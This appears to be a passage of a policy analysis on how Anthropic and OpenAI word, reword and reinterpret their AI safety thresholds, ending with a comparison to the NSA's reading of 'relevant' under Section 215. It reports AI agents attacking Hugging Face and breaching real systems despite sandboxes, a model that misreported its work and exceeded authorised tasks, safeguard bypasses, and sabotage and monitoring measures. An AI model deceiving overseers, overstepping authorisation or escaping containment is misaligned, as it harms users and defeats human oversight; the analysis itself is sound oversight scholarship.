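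In a footnote to its May 2025 policy, Anthropic had already said that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, since the extra risk from Anthropic's models would then be small. Williams and Freund warn that relying on such a clause would give a company an incentive to argue that its extra risk was small even when it wasn't.

Anthropic has since attached conditions to the argument. If it finds that industry-wide AI risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own share is low, it must describe its competitors' models and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. The board and the trust have to approve the Risk Report only if the argument plays "a major role". Anthropic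 has not specified who decides whether the role is major, so a chief executive who considered it minor might see no need to seek their approval.

### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize"

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the High level needs them before deployment, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but the company sets no maximum probability for such an event. Minimizing a risk ordinarily means making it as small as possible, but "sufficiently" weakens the promise to making it small enough.

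OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for what this phrase means in practice. Most of them describe a method in which staff identify the plausible ways a model could cause severe harm, choose a safeguard for each, and decide how to measure the safeguard and how well it must perform. The company therefore sets pass marks for individual safeguards, but the framework contains none that an outsider could check, and OpenAI describes its examples as illustrative.

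The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It considers the model's capabilities, the evidence that the safeguards work and the risk from other companies' models. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests or find the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

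OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that the change would not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition is weak by itself. If OpenAI blocked 99% of dangerous requests and the other developer blocked 50%, OpenAI could fall to 51% and still be more protective. Only the requirement not to "meaningfully" increase the overall risk would prevent such a reduction.

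A company can also make its safeguards sufficient by choosing who gets the model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released a model to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026. OpenAI built the model to find and exploit security flaws, and its researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. A filter that blocked such work would defeat the model's purpose, so its safety depends heavily on the vetting. OpenAI planned to offer the model to every approved customer of the same programme within weeks, so the vetting would have to work for a larger group.

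OpenAI had learned that summer that some of its protections were inadequate. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that hundreds of the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had relied on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to contain the agents, and it had not monitored every test in which models could use tools. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic then found that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

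Some of OpenAI's new requirements are much more exact than "sufficiently minimize". In August 2026, OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. A company can check whether it met a 30-minute limit, but someone still had to judge that 30 minutes was fast enough. By late September, according to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI had monitoring software designed to flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes.

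OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised revision of its Preparedness Framework. In the existing text, it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, and it promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards for that level. When OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, it set out stronger safeguards in the announcement. This may satisfy the promise about halting development, which did not require the safeguards to be in the framework. By November, OpenAI had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release.

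### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government overrode Anthropic's judgement of its own safeguards. Anthropic had recently released Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos-class models with safeguards against use in cyberattacks and other misuse. On 12 June the government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

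According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It considered the bypass minor because it worked only in narrow circumstances and had exposed a few simple, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Testers inside and outside the company, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours testing Fable without finding a "universal" bypass, one that would unlock a wide range of its cyber capabilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can currently prevent every narrow bypass, so withdrawing models because of such bypasses would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry.

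As part of this defence, Anthropic made a marginal-risk argument. It argued that its safeguards made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already on the market, and that the bypasses it had seen gave attackers nothing specific to the more powerful Mythos class. Someone could accept both claims and still think the safeguards inadequate, if existing models were already too dangerous or if a small failure suggested larger ones would follow. The government may have reasoned this way, or it may have had evidence it did not share. The only detailed account of its reasons comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in playing down the bypass.

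The technology news site Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the bypass was minor and reported that even Kimi K2.7, an openly available model, could find the same flaws, but it acknowledged knowing very little about the specifics. Anthropic's policy could not settle the matter because it had no cyber threshold against which to measure Fable's safeguards. The company had removed the policy's references to cyber operations in February, and before that the policy had listed them only as a capability to keep assessing.

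Fable 5 returned after about three weeks with stricter safeguards, which Techzine expected to block some clearly harmless requests. Making the safeguards adequate therefore also restricted users who had nothing to do with the bypass.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI used an open-ended standard to stop one of its own releases. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as part of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work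 it had done.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model gave up less often when a task became hard. OpenAI decided that this improvement did not make up for more deception. It had no published formula for weighing the two.

The decision was commercially awkward because it became public just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, on the day Anthropic released a competing model. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, so it did not lose all its investment, but it gave up a launch it could have defended by pointing to the improvements. A company therefore does not always decide in its own favour when a standard is vague.

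OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Asianet Newsable reports that a Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents for that week, and that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Another incident soon after the attack on Hugging Face could have harmed OpenAI more than a delay would. Under less pressure, OpenAI might have interpreted the same standard more leniently.

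Because OpenAI has not published its threshold, outsiders can't determine how much deception it would have accepted. If a later model passes, they won't know whether the model behaved better or OpenAI lowered its standard. A simple rule that no new model may deceive users more often than its predecessor would also have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and anyone with the test results could have applied it. But the rule would also have stopped a model that lied slightly more often overall because it told more trivial lies, even if it told far fewer dangerous ones.

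## How thresholds are reworded or reinterpreted as models approach them

When a company publishes a threshold and later changes it, outsiders can compare the two versions and work out which models each would catch.

A company can also keep a threshold's wording but interpret it differently, which leaves less of a record. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy's text, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text and a list of the changes by the day they take effect. Reinterpreting the existing text requires none of these steps, because the policy leaves interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

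A company can change a policy without breaking a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by someone at Anthropic who is not writing on its behalf, points out that the company could always revise its policy, but acknowledges that readers could easily have thought the policy was binding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both may be right, since people can reasonably rely on a promise even if the company has kept the right to change it.

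### The new wording of CB-2

CB-2 is Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, a model crosses this threshold if it can "significantly help threat actors" make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The policy's example of a threat actor is a moderately resourced team with expert backing. The weapons must have the potential for damage "far beyond" that of "past catastrophes such as COVID-19". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) kept this wording in April.

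On 26 May, Anthropic replaced the earlier wording of CB-2 in version 3.3. A model now crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. The model must enable a well-resourced team to carry out the whole project, from designing the agent to spreading it, without recruiting a specialist the team would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred world leaders in the field. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top programmes.

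Two days later Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, its report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The *System Card* prints both wordings side by side and calls the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It adds that Anthropic's past arguments for why a model hadn't crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one.

If Anthropic had made the threshold much harder to reach, any model that fell short of the old version would still fall short of the new one. To tell whether the threshold became harder to reach, outsiders need a model that might have met the old version.

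In *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, Mowshowitz rejects the word "clarification". He calls the new text a "strictly harder threshold" and notes that Anthropic's own policy describes the change as a revision. He objects that Anthropic assumes a shortage of top specialists is the only bottleneck that matters, and that help of any other kind no longer counts.

Anthropic's new threshold sets a higher bar for the kind of help a model gives and a lower bar for the size of the catastrophe, so neither threshold is strictly higher than the other. Suppose a model raises an expert team's chance of success from 10% to 20% (these figures are invented), and the team already includes a world-leading specialist. The model has significantly helped the team, which could meet the old threshold, but it hasn't replaced anyone, so it doesn't meet the new one. Now suppose a model replaces the missing specialist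 for a team that wants a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19. That meets the new threshold, which covers harm "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19, but not the old one, which required far worse harm.

Anthropic can point to its earlier decisions as evidence that it only clarified the threshold. In April, under the old wording, it judged that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed CB-2 because the model was limited in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad ones. Those limits are much weaker evidence that a model cannot significantly help a leading scientist than that it cannot replace one, so Anthropic was apparently already using something like the new test. That supports its account of its intentions, though people who had read "significantly help" in its ordinary sense could not have known that the company meant something narrower.

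Anthropic explained the change only briefly, saying the new text would "better track the threat model of concern". A hypothetical example makes a fuller case for it. Suppose 300 people have the scarce expertise, 50,000 recent PhDs could do everything else, and one person in 10,000 from either group would join an attack. The expected number of willing attackers is then 0.03 among the specialists and 5 among the PhDs. A model that can replace the specialists would give the willing PhDs the expertise they lack, while one that only speeds up specialists would help almost nobody who would attack.

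But the argument works poorly for governments. A state weapons programme can hire or coerce specialists, so it may already have plenty of expertise and still gain a great deal from a model that speeds up their work. The old wording could cover that gain more easily than the new wording.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a second critique, questions whether Anthropic should have skipped new evaluations after rewriting the threshold. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8, without expert red-teaming or trials with human participants, because it considered the model no more capable than Mythos Preview. The critique points out that Opus 4.8 had scored higher on two of the tests. One of them involved designing DNA that gets past the screening of companies that synthesise it, and Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic attributed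 the gap to the automated grader, which it said had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. If that is correct, the test was still poor evidence that Opus 4.8 was the weaker model.

### The verdict on Mythos 5

On 9 June, two weeks after the rewording, Anthropic published a system card for Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model without the added safeguards and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 near the CB-2 threshold and concluded that it does not cross it, but called this conclusion "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

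The strongest evidence that the threshold had been crossed came from an exercise on plant disease. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop pathogen. Three of the biologists were plant pathology specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs produced better and more feasible plans than all three specialist pairs. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

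Six pairs is a small sample. If all six had been equally good, generalists would still have taken both of the top two places one time in five (3 of the 15 possible combinations). The result therefore doesn't show that the generalists were better, but they only had to be as good as the specialists for a model to replace specialist knowledge. A bigger weakness is that every pair used Mythos 5, so the exercise can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it, and therefore how much of their advantage the model removed.

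In a separate trial, five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological attack with the model's help. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the most in delivery and dissemination and the least in acquisition and production. All of their plans had critical gaps. Experts who tested the model called it the strongest they had evaluated, and several told Anthropic that it did work they would otherwise have asked a specialist consultant to do.

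Anthropic gave more weight to the model's failures. Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered novel, and it went ahead with plans even after detecting flaws in them. Its estimates were too optimistic, and it missed how errors accumulate over a long project. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. Anthropic also discounted the impressive test results because, in its experience, AI models do better on well-defined tests than in real work.

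The table applies both wordings to these findings.

| | Old wording (3.0 and 3.1) | New wording (3.3) | Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of help | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise | Likely speeds up expert teams and materially raises their chances; may replace top experts in a few areas |
| Who gets it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Well-resourced expert teams |
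| How much of the project | Make or obtain, and deploy | End to end, from design to dissemination | Help at most stages, but critical gaps in every plan |
| Size of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | No separate finding for each size |

Mythos 5 probably crossed the threshold under the old wording. Anthropic believes that the model can likely speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success", which seems to require helping them significantly. Anthropic could have argued that the weapons would not be far worse than COVID-19, or that a moderately resourced team would gain much less. It made neither argument in the system card, where it judged the model only against the new wording.

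Under the new wording, "not crossed" is defensible but not obvious. Anthropic reasoned that Mythos 5 doesn't replace "most forms of world-class human expertise", but the threshold is crossed if a team can do with the model what would otherwise require recruiting one specialist. Anthropic thinks the model may now be able to replace top experts in a few areas. If it can, a team whose only missing expert is in one of those areas might already have what it needs.

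Anthropic also applied different burdens of proof to its two thresholds. It was not fully confident that Mythos 5 crossed CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, but treated the model as having crossed it and said it would do so by default "without compelling evidence to the contrary". Anthropic also had doubts about CB-2, but treated the model as not having crossed it. If Anthropic had required compelling evidence that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, its description of the model as near the border would hardly have been enough.

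### What a CB-2 finding would have changed

A finding that Mythos 5 crossed CB-2 would have triggered Anthropic's plan to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers. The company did much of this anyway. It gave Fable 5 new classifiers (filters that detect certain topics) to restrict access to frontier biology research. When they trigger in Anthropic's apps, an older Claude Opus model answers instead. Vetted researchers can apply for access to Mythos 5's full biological capabilities. Anthropic also kept its ASL-3 security and promised a fuller review of the threat in a later Risk Report.

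The largest gap was in security, where Anthropic recommends protecting CB-2 models against even well-resourced attackers. The company acknowledged that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not believe that such states were prioritising these attempts, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market.

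A positive finding would not have forced Anthropic to fix this, because the stronger security is only a recommendation. But Anthropic would have had to discuss in its Risk Report whether it met that recommendation for a model it acknowledged had crossed the threshold. It would have had difficulty saying yes, since it had already conceded that a determined state might succeed. With a negative finding, Anthropic did not have to admit that it fell short of the recommendation, and most of the practical safeguards stayed in place.

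In the system card for the next model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again judged that the model fell short of CB-2, though "with some uncertainty". It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

### The ASL-3 security footnote

Anthropic made a smaller change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) amended a footnote listing the attackers that Anthropic's security did not have to stop. Previously, the only insiders on the list were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a very capable foreign government. The new list included all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting for themselves or anyone else.

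Anthropic called this a minor revision on its policy page. It explained in the changelog that its scenario for known weapons involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get access through a universal bypass of the safeguards than through theft. Anthropic also thought employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the model. Its scenarios for automated AI research mostly involved sabotage by the AI system itself, which doesn't require stolen weights.

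This argument is reasonable about how common each route is, but it leaves out how far a theft could spread. If a single employee copied the weights and posted them online, anyone in the world could use the model without safeguards. Anthropic could patch a bypass within days but could not recall the weights. Whether the footnote was a good decision therefore depends on how likely a leak was, and the changelog has no estimate of that.

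The change lowered the standard Anthropic had to meet. It may not have affected the launch, since Anthropic has not published evidence that it would have failed the earlier standard. The explanation did not depend on recent events, so Anthropic could have given it when it revised the policy six weeks earlier.

### The threshold for automated AI research

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the threshold in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

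Anthropic put two thresholds in its place. One covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic describes this threshold as similar in spirit to AI R&D-4 and believes that several of its past models would meet it, so the new policy covers more models. But the requirements are weaker. Anthropic previously had to explain how it had reduced the main risks of misaligned models. It now plans to describe the risks in its Risk Reports and recommends that developers make a strong argument against sabotage. Anthropic expects to follow this recommendation itself but does not guarantee that it will.

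The other threshold concerns research automation. In Anthropic's first version, a model crossed it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling the rate of AI progress, or only doubling the productivity of researchers. These are different because twice as much research effort may produce less than twice as much progress. In April, Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of progress.

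Version 3.1 also added another way for models to cross the threshold, which is to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model that could replace every junior researcher but no senior one would not cross this way, though it would have crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic wrote on its policy page that the April edits did not significantly change the substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" intended to express its meaning better.

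In July, version 3.4 made the threshold harder to meet. The April text compared actual progress with the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The July text adds a second comparison, with the fastest pace Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without such help. Suppose that earlier pace was 8 points a year on a capability index, and that progress without AI would now have slowed to 5. An actual pace of 12 would meet the April threshold of 10, which is twice the expected pace, but not the July threshold of 16, which is twice the fastest earlier pace. Anthropic also now describes a trend that "seems likely to lead" to still greater acceleration, rather than one that "could lead" to it.

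Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. It argues that if help from AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, the steady trend may well continue. That is a fair reason to narrow the threshold for this purpose. But if progress would halve without AI tools, the company already depends heavily on systems whose errors or sabotage could affect its research. Under the July wording, that does not count as crossing the threshold, though the sabotage threshold may cover it.

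The June verdict on Mythos 5 partly anticipated this change. Anthropic found that the model was far from replacing its researchers, especially senior ones, and gave examples from 886 everyday uses. In 41 of those uses, the model stated an unverified guess as fact. Anthropic also argued that AI had not dramatically accelerated progress, because a capability index was still rising at a roughly constant rate. Under the wording then in force, this evidence was not conclusive, because progress might have slowed sharply without AI. Anthropic said that its unpublished internal measures of AI's contribution did not show a doubling, but its automated tests could no longer rule out a dramatic acceleration.

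### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing condition

OpenAI did not change its Preparedness Framework for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released on 5 February 2026. Instead, it explained in the model's safety report how it interpreted the framework's wording.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The company wrote in *GPT-5.3-Codex* that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune's *OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex warns unprecedented cybersecurity risks* (2026). Either way, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the company releases a High model.

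OpenAI did apply safeguards against misuse. It trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal credentials. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors also looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. Vetted users could get broader access.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law GPT-5.3-Codex AI model watchdog claims* (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework also requires protections against a High model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before release. It alleged that this broke California's SB 53, which among other things prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

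OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards for any model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI reads it as requiring them only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without supervision. On OpenAI's reading, a model that is skilled at hacking but cannot act alone for long needs no extra safeguards.

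The second condition makes sense because a model that can write an attack but can't carry out a long plan would have difficulty using its skill against its own developer. But OpenAI needed the framework to include this condition and the model not to meet it. In the safety report, OpenAI advertised GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". That may still fall short of long-range autonomy, but a company that relies on the difference should publish how it measured it.

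Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...* (2026) reports that in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models used at scale inside the company. The attack is good evidence that such safeguards matter, but not evidence of what the framework required for an earlier model in February. No official ruling on the Midas Project's allegation appears to be public.

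### Telling clarification from retreat

Four questions help distinguish a company that is clarifying a promise from one that is evading it: when it made the change, whether the change tightened or loosened the obligation, whether it altered the verdict on any model, and whether the company published its reason before it needed the result.

| Change | Timing | Direction | Effect on verdicts | Reason |
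|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 footnote, May 2025 | 8 days before Opus 4 | Fewer attackers to stop | Lower standard for the first ASL-3 model | Published with the change |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Launch day | Safeguards required less often | May decide whether the launch complied | Published with the model |
| AI research, version 3.0, February 2026 | 14 days after the Opus 4.6 verdict | Higher bar for automation, lower bar for sabotage risk | Several past models meet the sabotage threshold | Published with the change |
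| CB-2, May 2026 | 14 days before the Mythos 5 verdict | Harder on kind of help, easier on size of harm | Mythos 5 probably crossed the old wording | One phrase with the change |
| AI research, version 3.4, July 2026 | 29 days after the Mythos 5 verdict | Harder to cross | No known verdict changed | Published with the change |

The timing of a wording change is easy to check, but it is limited evidence that a company is retreating from a threshold. Companies often discover that a phrase is unclear only when they have to apply it, so honest clarifications also tend to come just before a launch. Suppose 40% of honest clarifications and 80% of retreats come within two weeks of a major decision. Someone who thought the two equally likely should then, after seeing a change in that window, put the chance of a retreat at two in three. Anthropic also releases models so often that almost any date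 is close to a launch. It published system cards for at least five models between February and June 2026.

Outsiders can check whether a rewording loosened or tightened a threshold by describing a few hypothetical models and seeing which ones each version covers, as with the two weapons teams above. One loosening proves little, because a cautious first draft may have been too strict. A long series of changes that all lighten the company's obligations is harder to explain as clarification. Anthropic's record is mixed, since its sabotage threshold covers models that AI R&D-4 did not.

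The most informative test of a rewording is to apply both the old and new wordings to the new model and compare the verdicts. Anthropic applied the new CB-2 wording to its earlier negative verdicts, which would have stayed negative however much harder the threshold became to meet. It could also have published a verdict on Mythos 5 under the old wording. If both verdicts on Mythos 5 had been negative for good reasons, the dispute over "clarification" would have been nearly settled.

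Some clarifications are easy to accept because anyone can check them against an earlier document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 at first described the company as having promised sabotage reports for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Four days after its first corrections to the card, Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models". The added word narrows the promise, but Anthropic explained that it was restoring the language of the original commitment.

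A reason is more convincing if the company published it before seeing the test results, because it could not have chosen the reason to fit them. Publishing the reason on the day of the change doesn't rule this out if the company has already tested the next model privately. Anthropic doesn't say in the Mythos 5 system card what it knew about the model's biological abilities on 26 May, but it had probably seen some results, since the verdict was only two weeks away. OpenAI left even less time for objections, because it explained its reading of the autonomy condition on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Nobody outside the company could dispute that reading until the model was in use.

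## How "relevant" was read to cover all phone records

Congress added "relevant" to Section 215 on 9 March 2006. On 24 May, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect phone companies' call records in bulk. The amended text did not mention bulk collection, so the programme's legality depended on how the government and the court interpreted "relevant".

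### What Congress wrote

*On the Bulk Collection of Tangible Things* (2014), by Kris, a former assistant attorney general for national security, quotes the congressional negotiators' report, which calls the 2006 wording a compromise between a House bill and a Senate bill.

The Senate bill set a stricter test. Records had to be relevant and also had to concern a foreign power or its agent, a suspect's activities, or someone in contact with a suspect. The final law kept these categories only as a list of records presumed relevant. The negotiators said Congress did not intend to stop the FBI from getting anything it could already get under Section 215, so they apparently expected the new limit to block very little.

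*Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata Under Section 215* (2013), the U.S. government's white paper on the programme's legal basis, pointed out that Congress had rejected the Senate's narrower wording and inferred that it wanted a flexible standard. That inference is fair up to a point, but Congress could have had a much more modest reason. Suppose a suspect spent a night at a hotel under a false name and the FBI asks for the guest list. Most of the guests would fail the Senate's test, yet the list is plainly relevant in the ordinary sense. Congress could have rejected the Senate's wording to allow that kind of request without wanting the FBI to collect records about the whole country.

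The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Amended Memorandum Opinion* (2013), by Judge Claire Eagan, relies on a comparison with criminal law. Prosecutors seeking a court order for phone records must offer "specific and articulable facts" showing that the records are "relevant and material" to a criminal investigation. Section 215 required neither specific facts nor materiality. Eagan concluded that Congress had deliberately set a lower standard for intelligence work and had compensated by limiting how the government keeps and shares the records. The comparison is good evidence that a weak link to an investigation was enough, but it doesn't settle whether each record needed that link or only the database as a whole.

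### From the president's authority to the court's

The NSA was already collecting phone records in bulk when Congress amended Section 215. President George W. Bush had authorised the collection in October 2001, outside the procedures of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Kris's account of what followed relies partly on a leaked document that appears to be a draft report by the NSA's inspector general. The government had not acknowledged the document as genuine. According to the document, a dispute between the White House and the Justice Department in March 2004 led the president to stop the bulk collection of internet metadata and seek the FISA court's approval to resume it.

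The FISC gave that approval in July 2004, twenty months before Congress added a relevance test to Section 215. The court used a different part of FISA, written for devices that record the numbers a phone dials, but that part also required the information to be "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The Center for National Security Studies (2014), a civil liberties group that filed a brief with the court, objects that the 2004 opinion deferred to the executive branch on which information might have intelligence value. The court wrote in 2010 that a finding of relevance for bulk collection had "most crucially depended on the conclusion that bulk collection is necessary" for the NSA's tools.

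In 2011 the NSA reviewed the internet programme, found that it no longer met operational expectations, and shut it down. The NSA's tools may well have needed bulk records to work, but that is weak evidence that investigations needed the records, since investigators could evidently do without the tools.

The government collected phone records under the president's authority for longer, until 2006, when, according to the leaked draft, a phone company's resistance prompted the move to the court. The government filed its legal memorandum on 23 May 2006, and the court issued its order the next day. The judge may have had more than a day to consider the request, because the court normally reviews a proposed application before the government files the final one.

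The 2006 order set rules for the programme, including a list of seven NSA officials who could approve searches, but it apparently did not explain why everyone's phone records were relevant. The Center for National Security Studies, which was arguing against the programme, states that no court produced a formal opinion upholding this interpretation until 2013. Eagan's opinion is consistent with that account. To explain why the phone records are relevant, she quotes the government's 2006 memorandum and the court's rulings on other bulk collections, but cites no reasoning from the 2006 order. The court did write an opinion about phone records in December 2008, but it addressed whether a separate privacy law prevented companies from handing them over.

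### The argument from necessity

The government's argument, which Eagan accepted, has five steps:

1. Terrorists use the phone network, so records of their calls are somewhere in the companies' files.
2. Nobody can tell in advance which records those are.
3. Analysts can find them only by gathering the records into one database and searching outward from a number they already suspect.
4. The investigations therefore need the whole database.
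5. Whatever an investigation needs in this way is relevant to it, so the whole database is relevant.

In the words of the 2006 memorandum, all the records are relevant because "the success of this investigative tool depends on bulk collection".

Part of the argument is about time. Suppose the FBI learns in June that a terrorist has been using a certain phone number and wants to know whom he called over the past three years. If it starts collecting records in June, it sees only his later calls. Phone companies kept their records for varying periods, and Kris cites an NSA official's estimate of six to 18 months. The NSA kept them for five years. Each company also had only its own records, but a chain of calls could pass through several companies.

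Missing records hinder this kind of search more than they hinder an ordinary lookup. Suppose a chain of three calls connects a suspect to an unknown accomplice, and the NSA has a 50% chance of holding any given call record. If the gaps are independent, it can trace the whole chain only 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If it holds 90% of the records, it can trace the chain about 73% of the time.

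But the NSA's database was never complete. Kris quotes Michael Morell, who served on a group that reviewed the programme for President Barack Obama, as writing that it covered "only a subset of the total calls made". If it hypothetically covered 70% of calls, the NSA could trace about a third of three-call chains. That might still be well worth having, but "necessary" could then only mean that more records would make the tool work better, which is true of nearly any addition to the database. Morell wanted to expand the programme to all phone metadata and to email.

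The U.S. government also made weaker claims than the court in places. It called the NSA's analysis "not feasible" without bulk records, but it argued more cautiously that losing them "would significantly diminish the effectiveness" of the NSA's tools. It said phone companies might be able to do some of the work, though this could require significant investment and new laws. Whether bulk collection was necessary therefore depended partly on how much the government was willing to spend and how much delay it would accept. Congress later gave phone companies a role of this kind in its 2015 reform.

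The first two steps of the argument also apply to many other kinds of records. Terrorists rent cars, buy tools and see doctors, and nobody knows in advance which records are theirs. Kris quotes the legal commentator Benjamin Wittes, who could see how a complete dataset might be relevant even though calls to a pizza restaurant in Peoria, Illinois, are not. Wittes asked whether, under this theory, all data would be relevant to all investigations.

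Supporters of the programme answered that a set of records can reveal something that no single record does. They cited an exercise by the sociologist Kieran Healy, who took membership lists of political clubs in colonial Boston and looked only at who belonged to which. Paul Revere stood out as the man who connected much of the network. But Healy began with the clubs of known revolutionaries, which is closer to collecting the phone records of suspects and their contacts than to collecting everyone's. The exercise shows that connections are informative, but it doesn't establish how broad a collection has to be.

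In the fifth step, the meaning of "relevant" changes. A record is ordinarily relevant to an investigation if it has something to do with the people or events under investigation. The government argued that "investigation" also includes the methods investigators use, so a record can be relevant because investigators need it to use a method. The Center objects that this makes relevance an "elastic statutory term" that expands as computers improve, giving the government more power under the same wording. An agency in 1950 with only paper files could not have argued that every phone record in the country was relevant, because it had no way to search them all.

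### How the court settled the four open questions

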